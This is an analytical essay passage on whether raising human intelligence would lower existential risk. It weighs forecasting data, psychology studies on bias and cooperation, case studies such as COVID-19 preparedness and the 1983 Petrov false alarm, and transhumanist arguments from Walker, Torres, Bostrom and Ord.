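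Nielsen (2024), in *How to be a wise optimist about science and technology?*, asks a similar question about "recipes for ruin", simple and cheap instructions that a small group could use to do catastrophic damage to humanity. He knows of none today but thinks people will probably discover some if science continues under present institutions. He gives the historical example of Admiral William Leahy, who had taught physics and chemistry, knew explosives well, and was certain that the atomic bomb would never go off. To someone who doesn't know nuclear physics, it seems impossible that bringing together two lumps of metal, each light enough for one person to carry, could destroy a city. Leahy's mistake suggests that present knowledge is a poor guide to what is physically possible.

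It doesn't show how likely the next surprise is to be cheap, easy and impossible to defend against. Nielsen admits his belief rests largely on intuition. He suspects physicists and chemists find such recipes plausible because they have a feeling for how much potential the physical world hides, and that many economists lack this feeling. In *Vulnerable world hypothesis*, the economist Robin Hanson (2018) is sceptical that technological progress is making the world more vulnerable in this way, and warns against relying too much on governance.

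Nielsen expects recipes for ruin, but he writes that he would probably leave the problem to future generations if superintelligence were not on the horizon, because people have dealt surprisingly well with the problems science has created so far. So even someone who finds the urn argument convincing may not think the background risk without AI is urgent.

### Whether the danger will pass

If invention keeps adding dangers, later centuries should be more dangerous than this one. Yet many people who think existential risk is high now expect it to fall. According to this view, the *time of perils hypothesis*, risk will stay high for a limited period, perhaps a few centuries, and then drop to a very low level if humanity survives. The astronomer Carl Sagan imagined that some civilisations learn to limit what they do with technology and survive such a period, while others perish. Ord similarly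 hopes for "existential security", a state in which humanity has brought the risk down and keeps it down.

Thorstad uses a simple model to explain why the level of risk matters. Suppose that each century of human life has value *v* and carries the same extinction risk *r*. The expected value of the future is then *v*(1 − *r*)/*r*, which is 4*v* if the risk is 20% a century and 999*v* if it is 0.1%.

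Now suppose someone reduces this century's risk by a fraction *f* and leaves later risk unchanged. The chance of surviving the century rises by *fr*, and surviving it is worth *v*/*r*, the value of the century itself plus everything expected afterwards. The gain is *fr* × *v*/*r* = *fv*, which doesn't depend on the level of risk. Halving this century's risk is worth half a century of human life, whether the risk was 20% or 2%, because in a dangerous world those saved are likely to perish soon anyway.

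Enhancement might also lower risk in every later century. In Thorstad's model, permanently reducing risk by a fraction *f* is worth *f*/(1 − *f*) × *v*/*r*, where *v* is the value of a century and *r* is the initial risk per century. If that risk is 20%, lowering it by a tenth forever is worth five-ninths of a century, and lowering it by nine-tenths forever is worth 45 centuries. Forty-five centuries is a large benefit, but much smaller than the astronomical numbers common in arguments about existential risk.

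The result changes if the danger is temporary. If the risk is 20% a century for two centuries and 0.1% a century afterwards, lowering this century's risk by a tenth, to 18%, is worth 16 centuries. If the later risk is 0.01%, the same reduction is worth 160. But if the dangerous period lasts fifty centuries, the reduction is worth only about a tenth of a century, because humanity would almost certainly not survive until the safe period.

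So people who rate present risk highly and also consider reducing it astronomically important must expect the danger to be severe but short-lived. Thorstad thinks the usual reasons for expecting this are weak. The first is that humanity will become wiser, but he says neither Sagan nor Ord explains how this will happen or why it would reduce risk so much. If greater unity led each country to care about everyone's safety and not only its own, a country with 5% of the world's population would have twenty times as many people to consider, and China and India, with more than 15% each, fewer than seven times as many. These increases are much smaller than the 200-fold fall in risk, from 20% to 0.1%, that his example requires.

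Thorstad finds an economic argument by Leopold Aschenbrenner more convincing. As people grow richer, extra consumption matters less to them and they have more to lose, so they should spend more on safety. In Aschenbrenner's model, risk rises at first and later falls towards zero. But in the model, risk comes from consumption, whereas the people most worried about existential risk mainly fear new technology. Safety research can also be dangerous, as asteroid deflection shows. And the model assumes that societies spend the right amount on safety, although each country would prefer to let others pay.

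According to Riley Harris's summary of the paper, Thorstad argues that settling other planets is unlikely to help against the most worrying dangers, such as bioterrorism and misaligned AI. Thorstad is replying to people who expect settlement to make humanity safe.

In a footnote, Thorstad sets aside the important argument that AI could end the perilous period, for example by putting civilisation under the control of a single entity able to manage the risks. A reader of Harris's summary objected that this is the main reason most people believe in a time of perils, so Thorstad had attacked a straw man. Another reader replied that a paper can't deal with everything, and that the idea of a godlike, well-aligned AI fixing everything forever is far from proven. The objection limits what Thorstad has established, but it doesn't supply the missing evidence for the time of perils hypothesis.

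Thorstad asks what would make humanity wiser. Advocates of enhancement can offer it as the mechanism, but they still need to show that greater intelligence would reduce risk by the required factor. His model is also compatible with a high estimate of risk this century, the only period Ord's figures cover. The model implies that reducing this risk is less valuable if later centuries are just as dangerous. Premise 1 can therefore be true even if the time of perils hypothesis is false, but enhancement would then achieve much less unless its protection lasted.

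### How far to trust the numbers

Human extinction has never happened, so there are no data on its frequency, but humanity's long survival is evidence about natural risks. *Homo sapiens* has existed for roughly 300,000 years, or 3,000 centuries. If the natural risk of extinction had been 1% per century, the chance of surviving this long would have been less than one in a trillion. At 0.1% per century it would have been about 5%, and at 0.01% about 74%. This record of survival is slightly less reassuring than it looks, because only survivors can examine it. But it still gives Ord's low estimate for natural pandemics more support than his estimates for new technologies can have.

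Modern technology has no comparable record. The chance of going eighty years without an existential catastrophe is 93% at Ord's rate of 0.088% a year, and about 99% at the superforecasters' much lower rate. Humanity's survival since 1945 is therefore almost no evidence for one rate over the other.

Smaller disasters have historical frequencies, but forecasters still have to interpret them. Williams reports that the XPT teams most often put the historical rate of epidemics killing more than 1% of humanity within five years at 0.3% to 0.35% a year. At that rate, the chance of at least one by 2100 is about 20% to 24%. The participants' median forecasts for natural pathogens were much lower, at 3.63% among superforecasters and 8.14% among biorisk experts. They mostly adjusted the rate downwards because of modern medicine, and they disagreed about how far back to count. Forecasts of extinction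 have to extrapolate much further from much less data.

The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* scored forecasts on the 38 XPT questions, out of 172, whose answers had become known. Experts and superforecasters were almost equally accurate. Accuracy on these near-term questions had no significant correlation with people's estimates of long-term risk, so the results give no good reason to trust the alarmed forecasters over the calm ones, or the reverse.

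The superforecasters also underestimated progress in AI. Across four benchmarks, they gave an average probability of 9.7% to the progress that occurred, compared with 24.6% from the experts. This weakens the case for trusting them about technological surprises. However, both groups overestimated progress in green technology, expecting machines to capture at least thirty times as much carbon dioxide from the air in 2024 as they did.

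Karger (2023) reports in *Forecasting existential risks* that beliefs hardly converged after months of debate, even though participants had incentives to persuade each other. The largest disagreement was about AI, but the two groups' views on engineered pathogens moved further apart.

Premise 1 is about the risk if human intelligence stays as it is, which none of these estimates measures exactly. Williams notes that participants had to give an "all-things-considered" estimate, including their guesses about future policy. Someone who expected advanced AI or enhanced scientists to make pandemics harmless by 2060 would have given a lower figure for 2100. The risk without greater intelligence could therefore be higher than the forecast, or lower if part of the forecast risk came from AI or enhanced people inventing new weapons.

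Someone who can't decide between Ord and the superforecasters should average their estimates rather than adopt the lower one. Giving Ord's 8.4% a weight of one-tenth and the superforecasters' roughly 0.6% a weight of nine-tenths gives about 1.4%, more than twice the lower figure. Equal weights give 4.5%. A risk of one or two percent a century is large for an event that would end humanity, so premise 1 is reasonable on that basis. But most of the equal-weight average comes from Ord's personal judgement about engineered pathogens and inventions that nobody can yet describe.

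## Whether limited intelligence is what leaves humanity exposed

A background risk of one or two percent a century could have many causes. Premise 2 is that limited intelligence is a main cause, and that remedies which leave intelligence as it is will not be enough. One can test this on a particular failure by asking whether more intelligent people with the same interests, working under the same institutions, would have avoided it.

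Limited intelligence could do harm in four ways. Sometimes nobody has had the idea that would solve a problem. Sometimes people have the facts but fail to foresee the consequences. They may misjudge a danger because it is rare, too large to picture, or embarrassing for their own side to admit. And they may fail to cooperate even when cooperating would benefit them all.

### Missing ideas

People with very high test scores produce far more than their share of research and inventions. *Life paths and accomplishments of mathematically precocious males and females* (2014) follows 1,650 Americans who scored in the top 1% for mathematical reasoning at age 13 in the 1970s. About four decades later, they had produced 7,572 refereed articles, 85 books and 681 patents, or roughly 4.6 articles and 0.4 patents each. Vanderbilt University (2014) reported that in a group who had scored in the top 1 in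 10,000, 44% held doctorates by age 38, compared with 2% of the general population.

Extra ability continues to matter even at very high levels. *Creativity and Occupational Accomplishments Among Intellectually Precocious Youths* (Wai, Lubinski and Benbow, 2005) compared people within the top 1% and found that differences in their scores at age thirteen predicted doctorates, income, patents and tenure twenty years later.

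These studies follow people without changing anyone's intelligence, so they can't show how much of the achievement intelligence caused. A child who does well on a mathematics test at thirteen often also has educated parents and likes the subject. But if even part of the link is causal, a modest rise in average intelligence would matter a great deal, because it would greatly increase the share of people with very high scores. If everyone gained 15 IQ points, the share of people above 145 on today's scale would rise from one in 740 to one in 44. The share above 160 would rise from about one in 32,000 to one in 740, a 43-fold increase.

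Whether more such people would reduce existential risk depends on whether a lack of ideas is the obstacle. In *HIA and X-risk part 1*, Benson-Tilsen argues that doing good on a large scale takes more ideas than doing harm. Anyone with a knife can cut a patient open, but a surgeon has to know where to cut and what to do afterwards. He thinks the shortage is worst for problems that allow only one attempt, because nobody can learn from failures that kill everyone. His main example is aligning the first AGI, but he also includes good government, since the United States has only one government and it changes slowly.

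*Overview of strong human intelligence amplification methods* argues that the missing ideas for AI are beyond anyone alive. It therefore sets the goal at many people seven standard deviations above the mean, a level that about one person in a trillion would reach by chance. The chance that even one such person is alive today is less than one in a hundred. If the paper is right about the difficulty, raising the average IQ by 15 points would not be nearly enough.

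Engineered pandemics and nuclear war look different, because many of the useful ideas already exist. Nielsen also reports the objection that an army of super-Einsteins might help science surprisingly little, since much of science depends on facts that somebody has to observe, sometimes over long periods. He was discussing superintelligence, which he expects to remove many present obstacles and then run into new ones, but the objection applies at least as well to clever humans. A vaccine trial, for example, has to wait until enough participants have been exposed to the virus, however able the researchers are.

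### Foresight and one-sided judgement

Benson-Tilsen's example of foresight is a pandemic in its first weeks. Someone who has played with exponential growth since the age of eight sees the first thousand cases and the estimated rate of spread, and knows at once how afraid to be and how soon. If cases double every three days, a thousand become about a million in thirty days. Most adults could do this calculation with a pencil, so the advantage he describes is being comfortable enough with exponential growth to do it unprompted and believe the answer.

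*Large numbers cause magnitude neglect* (Boyce-Jacino, Peters and colleagues, 2022) reports four studies in which people struggled to grasp the difference between millions and billions in government spending. If people have the same difficulty with deaths, they will care too little about the difference between a terrible disaster and one that ends humanity.

The evidence that intelligence makes people fairer judges is much weaker than the evidence that it makes them inventive. Psychologists call the habit of weighing evidence in favour of what one already believes *myside bias*. In *Myside Bias, Rational Thinking, and Intelligence* (2013), Keith Stanovich, Richard West and Maggie Toplak describe an experiment on American students. One group read that a German car was eight times as likely as a typical family car to kill the occupants of another car in a crash, and 78.4% thought the United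 States should ban it. Another group read the same statistics about the Ford Explorer, an American car, and 51.4% thought Germany should ban it. Students above the median in ability were just as biased as those below it. In other work, the researchers examined 15 policy positions and found that the abler group was not less biased on any of them.

University students cover a narrow range of ability, which could hide a real relationship. But the pattern is not limited to national loyalty. The British Psychological Society's *What intelligence tests miss* also lists neglect of base rates (how common something is), framing effects and anchoring among the errors that are largely independent of intelligence. This holds when each participant sees only one version of a question and so has no cue to what is being tested.

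However, Burgoyne et al. (2021), in *Understanding the relationship between rationality and intelligence*, note that scores on tests of rationality and of fluid intelligence (the ability to solve unfamiliar problems) do correlate. Stanovich and his co-authors can explain both results. When instructions tell people to set aside their beliefs and judge only whether a conclusion follows from its premises, more intelligent people do better. Intelligence helps people override a bias once something has warned them of it, which seldom happens outside courtrooms.

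Yudkowsky and Soares hope for more than this. *Why would making humans smarter help?*, a page on the website for their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, compares today's alignment researchers to alchemists, who could not tell real knowledge of how to make gold from the feeling of having it. Yudkowsky and Soares think people one or two steps beyond Einstein or John von Neumann might notice when they were rationalising, and stop being systematically overconfident. No such people exist to test, and within the range that psychologists can study, the trend gives little reason to expect such an improvement.

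Some research suggests that ability can even make matters worse. In *Motivated numeracy and enlightened self-government*, Kahan, Peters and colleagues (2013) gave people a small table of results that is easy to misread. Suppose, with invented figures, that 200 of 300 patients improved with a skin cream and 100 of 120 improved without it. More people improved with the cream, but they were 67% of those who used it, compared with 83% of those who didn't. Numerate people were better at interpreting the table correctly when it described a skin treatment. When the same numbers described a ban on guns, answers split along political lines, and the split was widest among the most numerate. Kahan and his colleagues concluded that numerate people check the arithmetic selectively, to reach the result that suits their politics.

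Other researchers have had trouble reproducing this. *No association between numerical ability and politically motivated reasoning* (2023) reports the contrary result from a large American probability sample. *Reasons and the "Motivated Numeracy Effect"* reports motivated reasoning in general but no extra bias among the numerate, though Kahan objected that the sample was smaller and less varied than his. In *Motivated numeracy and active reasoning in a Western European sample*, 746 people answered questions about immigration, and the most numerate were no more polarised than the rest, though the sample was well below the planned size.

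A study from the pandemic supports Kahan's view. The psychologist Brittany Shoots-Reinhard and her colleagues surveyed 1,267 Americans in five waves between February and July 2020, and tested their numeracy and vocabulary. According to PsyPost's *Study finds coronavirus related polarization is stronger among people higher in cognitive ability*, liberals and conservatives disagreed more about COVID-19 the higher they scored. Perhaps people who score higher follow politics more closely and so learn their party's position sooner. It is unclear from the studies whether intelligence worsens political bias, but hardly any of them suggest that it cures it. If a danger becomes a partisan issue, as the pandemic did, a more intelligent public might therefore agree about it no more than the present one does.

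### Cooperation

The most direct evidence that intelligence helps people cooperate comes from *Intelligence, Personality and Gains from Cooperation in Repeated Interactions* (Proto, Rustichini and Sofianos, 2016). Its experiments involved 792 people in all. In the main sessions, the economists tested university students on abstract reasoning, then sorted them into higher-scoring and lower-scoring groups without telling them how. Two days later the students played the *prisoner's dilemma*, a game in which each player does better by defecting, whatever the other does, but both do better if both cooperate than if both defect. If both cooperated, each got 48 points, and if both defected, each got 25. If only one defected, the defector got 50 and the cooperator 12. After every round there was a 75% chance that the same pair would play again.

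The higher-scoring and lower-scoring groups began with similar rates of cooperation. Over the session, the rate climbed to between 80% and 90% in the higher-scoring groups but stayed at about 40% in the lower-scoring ones. The main reason was that lower scorers more often stopped cooperating after a round in which both players had cooperated, giving up a lasting benefit to gain two points immediately. Proto and his co-authors liken this to "goal neglect", in which people can state a rule but fail to apply it.

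Niceness alone does not explain why higher scorers cooperated more. When the economists cut the chance of another round to 50%, cooperation was low in both kinds of group, apart from one unusual session. The payoffs may explain the drop. Suppose a player can either always defect or cooperate until the other player defects. With a 75% chance of another round, cooperating with a partner who follows the same cooperative strategy earns 192 points on average, 67 more than always defecting against that partner. Cooperating with someone who always defects earns 13 points less than defecting. Cooperation therefore has the higher expected payoff if the chance of a cooperative partner is above 16%. With a 50% chance of another round, the possible gain falls to 21 points and the possible loss stays at 13, so the chance must be above 38%. In the *stag hunt*, a game in which nobody can gain by breaking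 an agreement, the two groups did equally well.

Intelligence helped where cooperation was worth sustaining but tempting to break. It made little difference when the incentives to cooperate were weaker, or when they were strong enough that people cooperated anyway. Some arms control resembles the game that higher scorers played well, since states deal with each other for decades and a small advantage can tempt one of them to cheat. The comparison fails for a state that expects to be destroyed within a week, because it has no future cooperation to protect. The players were also anonymous students playing for about £20, and they did not answer to generals or voters.

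Groups in real life are mixed, so Proto, Rustichini and Sofianos (2022), in *Intelligence, Errors and Cooperation in Repeated Interactions*, are relevant here. They ran the game with 214 people in Heidelberg, sorting some by score and mixing the others. The mixed groups cooperated more overall. In about the first half of the session, lower scorers playing among themselves cooperated some 22% less often than the mixed groups, and the gap lasted. Higher scorers playing among themselves cooperated about 10% more often than the mixed groups at first, but later there was no significant difference. Lower scorers learned to cooperate by playing with higher scorers, who earned less and became less forgiving as a result. This gives some reason to hope that a minority of enhanced people could improve a whole society. However, Lambrecht, Proto and colleagues, in *Intelligence Disclosure and Cooperation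 in Repeated Interactions*, found that telling players each other's scores reduced cooperation, because higher scorers trusted lower scorers less. The same could happen with enhanced people, since they might be easy to identify.

Cooperation is only part of what makes a group effective. In 2010 the psychologist Anita Woolley and her colleagues had 699 people work on a range of tasks in teams of two to five. Some teams did well at nearly everything, but their success depended only weakly on the average or highest intelligence of their members. It depended more on how well members read other people's feelings and how evenly they shared the conversation. Timothy Bates and Shivani Gupta later found instead that members' intelligence accounted for most of the differences between teams. If Woolley is right, running a committee better might improve its work as much as having cleverer members would.

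Some writers compare countries' average IQ with their income, growth or quality of government. These comparisons are weak evidence. In some countries researchers have tested few people, or mainly the residents of rich cities. Schooling and childhood health affect test scores, and rich, well-governed countries provide more of both, so high scores may be a result of good government rather than its cause. The sample is also small, with fewer than 200 countries, and neighbours share so much history that they aren't independent cases. Even a simple estimate of how many people score above 145 depends heavily on the world's average IQ. It is about 11 million if the average is 100, but only about a million if the average is 90. None of these comparisons measures existential risk, and the countries that fought the two world wars and built the first atomic bombs had some of the best universities in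 the world.

### Preparing for COVID-19

Failures before and during the COVID-19 pandemic had different causes at different stages. Before the pandemic, governments knew enough to prepare. SARS, another coronavirus, had spread to more than two dozen countries in 2003, and in September 2019 an international panel, the Global Preparedness Monitoring Board, warned of a fast-moving, lethal respiratory pandemic.

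Many did not act on it, and the incentives to do so were poor. The United States handed out tens of millions of masks from its national stockpile during the 2009 influenza pandemic and never fully replaced them. Work on SARS vaccines lost its funding once the disease had gone. Officials get no thanks for spending money on a disaster that doesn't come, and if they save the money, they may have left office before the disaster arrives. Any clever official could have seen that these incentives were a reason not to buy the masks.

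Britain did plan, but mainly for influenza. This looks more like poor foresight, since SARS had already shown what a coronavirus could do. South Korea planned better after MERS, a related disease, spread through its hospitals in 2015 and infected 186 people. It changed its laws so that laboratories could get new tests approved quickly in an emergency. Someone who believed in national IQ might credit the country's high test scores for its better planning, but Koreans did not become more intelligent between 2015 and 2020.

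When the new virus appeared in Wuhan, the police reprimanded a doctor who had warned his colleagues. Incentives had failed again, because local officials had reason to suppress bad news. Through February 2020, leaders in Europe and America watched case numbers grow and did little. Benson-Tilsen's point about exponential growth applies best to this stage, when more intelligent leaders might have acted weeks sooner. But many epidemiologists already understood the growth, so listening to them might have been enough.

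At the end of March, the World Health Organization was still telling the public that the disease was not airborne. Much of the evidence was new, but many experts also held to an old doctrine that few diseases travel far through the air. They were highly intelligent, but they had a theory to defend, and Stanovich's work suggests that more intelligence would not prevent this kind of failure.

The Covid-19 vaccine is the clearest case in which a lack of ideas was not the obstacle. Chinese scientists published the virus's genetic sequence on 11 January 2020, and Moderna and its government partners settled on a vaccine design two days later. Trials and manufacturing took up nearly all of the following eleven months. But the design relied on decades of difficult research, and more capable researchers might have had the method ready in time for the 2003 SARS outbreak.

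### The false alarm of 1983

Shortly after midnight on 26 September 1983, a new Soviet satellite system reported that the United States had launched a missile, and then four more. Stanislav Petrov, the officer on duty, told his superiors that it was a false alarm. The system had registered sunlight reflecting off high clouds as missile launches.

The first failure was a lack of knowledge, because the engineers had not foreseen this alignment of sun, cloud and satellite. Better engineers might have foreseen it, but it is hard to predict every way a new machine can go wrong, and most engineers find such faults by using the machine.

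Petrov's judgement, however, was excellent. He reasoned that a real attack would involve far more than five missiles, he distrusted the new system, and ground radar showed nothing. Suppose, using invented numbers, that the chance of an American attack on any given night was one in 100,000 and the chance of a false alarm was one in 1,000. An alarm would then mean an attack about 1% of the time. If only one real attack in fifty would begin with so few missiles, the chance that the alarm was real falls to about 0.02%. Someone who neglected base rates would think an alarm from a reliable system was almost certainly real.

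Petrov's intelligence only partly explains why he made the safe decision. He also had an engineer's training and the nerve to trust his own reasoning over a flashing screen, though he later admitted that he had not been sure the alarm was false. A more intelligent officer who feared punishment might have passed the alarm upwards, as his orders required. A rule that nobody reports an attack until two independent kinds of sensor agree would have protected the world even with an ordinary officer on duty.

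A mistake could matter so much because of the incentives on both sides. Each side kept missiles ready to fire within minutes because it feared losing them in a surprise attack. Intelligent planners had designed this arrangement, and it made some sense given the other side's missiles. It is uncertain how close the alarm came to causing a war, since Petrov's superiors might have dismissed it too.

### Whether incentives are to blame

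Both cases support the rival explanation, that people mostly know enough to be much safer but have too little reason to act on it. Benson-Tilsen gives a version of it in *HIA and X-risk part 2*, which collects every argument he can think of against his own position. Society does not reward work that benefits everyone but only in the long term, so clever people will tend to do something else. Fraud and injustice make this worse, because a person who expects others to cheat has less reason to be honest. He also notes that getting a dangerous technology regulated takes patient explanation, time for busy politicians to understand the danger, and the strength to resist lobbyists, none of which depends mainly on brilliant ideas.

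A reader of the essay made the related objection that almost none of the roughly 11 million people with an IQ above 145 work on reducing the risk from AI. The mathematician Terence Tao, for example, does not. Ten years ago these people might not have heard of the problem, but the reader thought this no longer excused them. The reader concluded that strategic competence, the ability to see what matters most and act on it, has surprisingly little to do with intelligence.

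Others disputed the figure of 11 million, for the same reason that comparisons of national IQ are unreliable, and new estimates ranged from one million to about 7.5 million. Correcting the number hardly affects the objection. But the objection omits a comparison with everyone else, and intelligence could matter a great deal while being far from sufficient. Suppose a thousand people work on the problem, and half of them are among five million people in the world who score above 145. Then one in 10,000 high scorers works on it, compared with one in 16 million other people, so high scorers are 1,600 times as likely to do so.

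The same invented numbers do weaken the case for enhancement as a remedy. If one in 10,000 people with scores above 145 becomes a researcher, creating a million more such people would add a hundred researchers. A foundation could add that many much sooner by paying salaries to able people alive today. Benson-Tilsen replied that he was still thinking this through, but expected to conclude that enhancement remains very valuable. He also expected to conclude that it is important to influence other traits, for instance through good parenting, and to improve the culture enhanced children would grow up in.

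His main reply to the whole diagnosis, in the earlier essay, is that if society rewards the wrong things, someone has to work out how to change that, and he has found the problem very hard. He argues that judgement and wisdom are difficult mental tasks, and that even good values depend on understanding, which often comes from unusually insightful people. He therefore thinks that people who call for better institutions instead of more intelligence are naming another problem that needs more intelligence.

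This is partly right, since nobody knows how to design a world government that would be both effective and safe from tyranny. But he makes the claim so broad that it is hard to see what could count against it. If governments fail to buy masks, he can say that nobody was clever enough to find a way to make them do it. A fairer test is whether a workable solution already exists and people have declined to use it. By that test, the empty stockpile and the missing second sensor were failures of will or organisation, and world government is still an unsolved problem.

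Another difficulty is which abilities the method would enhance. Benson-Tilsen defines intelligence broadly enough to include wisdom and good judgement, but he concedes that in practice enhancement would target IQ, because people can raise only what they can measure. An enhanced generation might be much better at mathematics and only slightly better at statecraft. Yudkowsky and Soares accept that enhanced researchers would still face incentive problems and would need a well-designed institution to work in. People today would have to build that institution.

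### Remedies that need no rise in intelligence

People at today's level of intelligence have already removed or reduced some great dangers. They had eradicated smallpox by 1980, with the United States and the Soviet Union working together during the Cold War. They have also cut the world's nuclear warheads from about 70,000 in 1986 to roughly 12,000, though that is still enough for a catastrophic war. But the Soviet Union signed the Biological Weapons Convention of 1972, which has no system of inspection, and went on to run the largest biological weapons programme in history.

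The most promising measures against pandemics work without anyone knowing the pathogen in advance. If each infected person infects three others, an outbreak shrinks once people cut transmission by more than two-thirds. Suppose cleaner indoor air halves transmission, and masks and staying home when ill cut what remains by 40%. Each infected person then infects 0.9 others on average, and the outbreak dies out. Surveillance gives people more time to put these measures in place. Detecting a disease at 1,000 cases rather than 32,000 gains five doublings, or about two weeks if cases double every three days.

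Several imperfect defences can together provide strong protection. If surveillance fails against 30% of engineered pathogens, vaccines come too late for 40%, and clean air is inadequate against 30%, all three fail together only 3.6% of the time, provided the failures are independent. Ord's estimate of one in 30 for the century would then fall to about one in 800. The failures may well not be independent, because a skilled attacker would choose a pathogen that defeats all three. But premise 2 is true of pandemics only if these defences also fail, and governments have not yet seriously tried them, even though clean air in public buildings mostly requires money.

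In 2002, Bostrom recommended *differential technological development*, which means reordering inventions so that protection is in place before the danger arrives. Suppose that a weapon is due in twenty years and the defence against it in thirty, and that without a defence the weapon carries a 1% risk of catastrophe each year. The ten years of exposure add up to a risk of nearly 10%. Bringing the defence forward by five years and delaying the weapon by five would remove that risk. Nielsen gives the example of an effective missile shield, which would have very different consequences if states built it before they had missiles rather than after.

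This takes foresight, because someone has to distinguish protective technologies from dangerous ones while both are still ideas. In a 1955 essay that Nielsen quotes, von Neumann warned that useful and harmful techniques lie so close together that "it is never possible to separate the lions from the lambs". The Australian researchers who made the lethal mousepox virus, for example, were trying to control a pest. Markets also provide little protection for strangers, because it sells badly. Still, most of the work can begin with easy cases, such as germicidal lamps and better masks, which nobody could plausibly turn into a weapon that kills millions.

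The hardest cases are recipes for ruin that no defence could stop, which Nielsen calls "dominant". He thinks easily made self-replicating machines might be one. Changing the order of inventions would not help, and the only protection would be to keep people from ever developing the science that leads to the recipe. Nobody knows how to do that everywhere and for ever without a frightening amount of surveillance, or even how to tell beforehand which branch of science to block. Premise 2 is most believable for these dangers, because people lack a solution and not just the will to use one. It is much less believable for nuclear war and the kinds of pandemic that people already know how to prepare for.

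## Whether smarter people would make humanity safer

Making people more intelligent could increase existential risk even if limited intelligence also contributes to it, because stopping a pandemic takes much the same skills as starting one. Premise 3, that more intelligence would lower total risk, is therefore true only if greater intelligence would prevent more risk than it creates.

### Walker's three options

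In his essay "Ship of Fools" (2009), Mark Walker defended transhumanism, the view that people can and should use technology to improve human biology. He hoped to make people smarter, happier, longer-lived and more virtuous, until they became *posthumans*, beings different enough to count as a new genus. He admitted that this experiment might be very dangerous, but wrote that "it is even more dangerous not to attempt it", since a future with only humans would probably end in extinction (quoted in First Things, *Saving Humanity, One Chip at a Time?*).

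Walker's main worry was biotechnology, which is giving more and more people the power to do enormous harm. One response is to keep developing biotechnology without using it to alter people. Walker attributed this policy to Francis Fukuyama, a political scientist who thinks equal rights depend on a shared human nature. Walker objected that Fukuyama has no answer to *dual use*, the fact that people can turn tools made for peaceful purposes into weapons.

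Humanity could instead give up the dangerous knowledge. Verdoux (2009), in *Transhumanism, Progress and the Future*, quotes Walker's reasons for thinking this hopeless. Governments would have to destroy both the tools of genetic engineering and the knowledge of it. Alcohol prohibition failed in the United States partly because the knowledge and equipment for brewing were everywhere, and the knowledge and equipment for genetic engineering are becoming widespread too. Every country would also have to take part, and few would give up the technology without assurances that the others were doing so.

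Walker thought that creating more capable successors was the least dangerous course. He argued that humans can already destroy civilisation, or soon will be able to, so posthumans could hardly do anything worse. The New Atlantis quotes him as saying that humanity has "almost hit the wall in our capacity for evil". He thought posthumans might do much better, because the most intelligent and virtuous beings would be the best leaders in a dangerous period.

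The wall Walker describes limits how bad the worst act can be, but not how many people will be able to commit it or how soon. Posthumans who were individually no more dangerous than today's worst humans could still raise the risk, because the chance that somebody uses a civilisation-destroying weapon grows with the number of people able to make one.

An article in The New Atlantis calls Walker's argument almost a tautology, since beings designed to be smarter and more virtuous will act that way if the design works. A reader of that article asked why the most intelligent, wise and good people do not run the world today, and why they would be more likely to if technology had created them. Walker's argument also depends on improving virtue along with intelligence, so it gives little support to programmes that would raise intelligence alone.

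Verdoux, a pen name of the writer Phil Torres, completed Walker's argument by conceding that creating posthumans would make self-destruction more likely, but arguing that the alternatives would raise the risk further. Bans, on this view, would drive research underground, and amateurs working in secret are more dangerous than professionals in controlled laboratories. But the argument leaves out the option of carrying on as now while building better defences. It also leaves out narrow bans, such as one on experiments that make pathogens more transmissible, which would not require anyone to give up existing knowledge of genetics.

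"The Case for Radically Enhancing Humanity" (Torres, Slate, 2018) considers malice and error separately, and calls enhancement a "mixed bag" against malice. Greater intelligence might soften some kinds of malice, such as that of apocalyptic terrorists, who divide the world into the saved and the damned partly because they cannot see it from anyone else's point of view. But Ted Kaczynski, who killed three people with home-made bombs, was a Harvard-educated mathematician. Some radical environmentalists start from true beliefs about the damage humanity does, so correcting their errors would not make them safe. Enhancement might also help malicious people find better ways to kill, and give many of them the means sooner.

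Torres was more hopeful about error. People with higher IQs have better health and a lower risk of dying early, perhaps because they make fewer mistakes that cause illness and injury. A more intelligent population might therefore be less likely to destroy itself by accident. Torres admitted that this evidence is indirect. It concerns mistakes that mostly endanger the person who makes them, such as climbing a ladder carelessly, while a careless virologist mostly endangers other people. The number of accidents also depends on how much dangerous work people do. If enhanced scientists halved the accident rate per experiment but ran three times as many experiments, accidents would rise by 50%.

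The essay quotes Bostrom's calculation that a 1% gain in cognitive performance across the world's 10 million scientists would speed up science about as much as adding 100,000 new scientists. Science might well speed up that much. Some of the extra effort would go into vaccines, but some would go into research that creates new disease threats.

### The reversal test

Bostrom and Ord (2006), in *The Reversal Test*, suspected that many objections to enhancement come from *status quo bias*, a preference for the current state of things merely because it is current. They imagined a safe and affordable way to raise intelligence, and asked anyone who thinks using it would be bad whether lowering intelligence would be good. Someone who thinks both changes would be bad must think that intelligence is now at a *local optimum*, a level better than any other nearby. Only a few of the many possible levels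 can be local optima, so it would be a remarkable coincidence if the present level were one of them, and anyone who believes it is should explain why.

The LessWrong page *Reversal test* applies the question to lifespan. Someone who thinks much longer lives would be bad should either welcome shorter lives or explain why the present length happens to be right.

Sometimes there is an explanation for why the status quo is best. Body temperature is close to 37°C, and a few degrees either way can be fatal, because the body's chemistry is adapted to that temperature. Bostrom and Ord accept that the status quo can pass their test, and offer a second test for people who think it does. Suppose that a chemical in the water supply is about to make everyone slightly less intelligent, and that gene therapy can permanently raise intelligence by just enough to compensate. Most people would want the therapy.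 Years later the chemical starts to disappear, which will leave everyone more intelligent than they were before it arrived. Anyone who would not reverse the therapy to prevent this has accepted a population more intelligent than the original one, and needs a reason for refusing to create it directly.

Bostrom and Ord conclude that the case for cognitive enhancement is very strong, judged by all its consequences, including health, wealth and enjoyment of life. In *HIA and X-risk part 1*, Benson-Tilsen applies their reversal test to existential risk alone. He argues that making people less intelligent would not lower the risk, and he finds it implausible that the present level is the safest one. He concludes that raising intelligence would probably lower the risk, but adds that this is not really a proof.

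His first step is less obvious than it looks. Before people could split atoms or engineer viruses, almost all existential risk was natural. If that risk was about one in 10,000 per century, as Ord estimates for natural pandemics, it was hundreds of times lower than the background risk he sees today. A species that never became clever enough to build nuclear weapons would have been much safer, at least for a few thousand centuries. Making people less intelligent today would not have the same effect, because they would still have the warheads and laboratories but understand them less well.

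Risk might also rise with intelligence up to some level and then fall, as people first learn to make terrible weapons and later learn to defend against them. If humanity is still on the rising part of this curve, a small gain in intelligence would increase the risk and only a large gain would reduce it. The reversal test doesn't show where on the curve humanity is.

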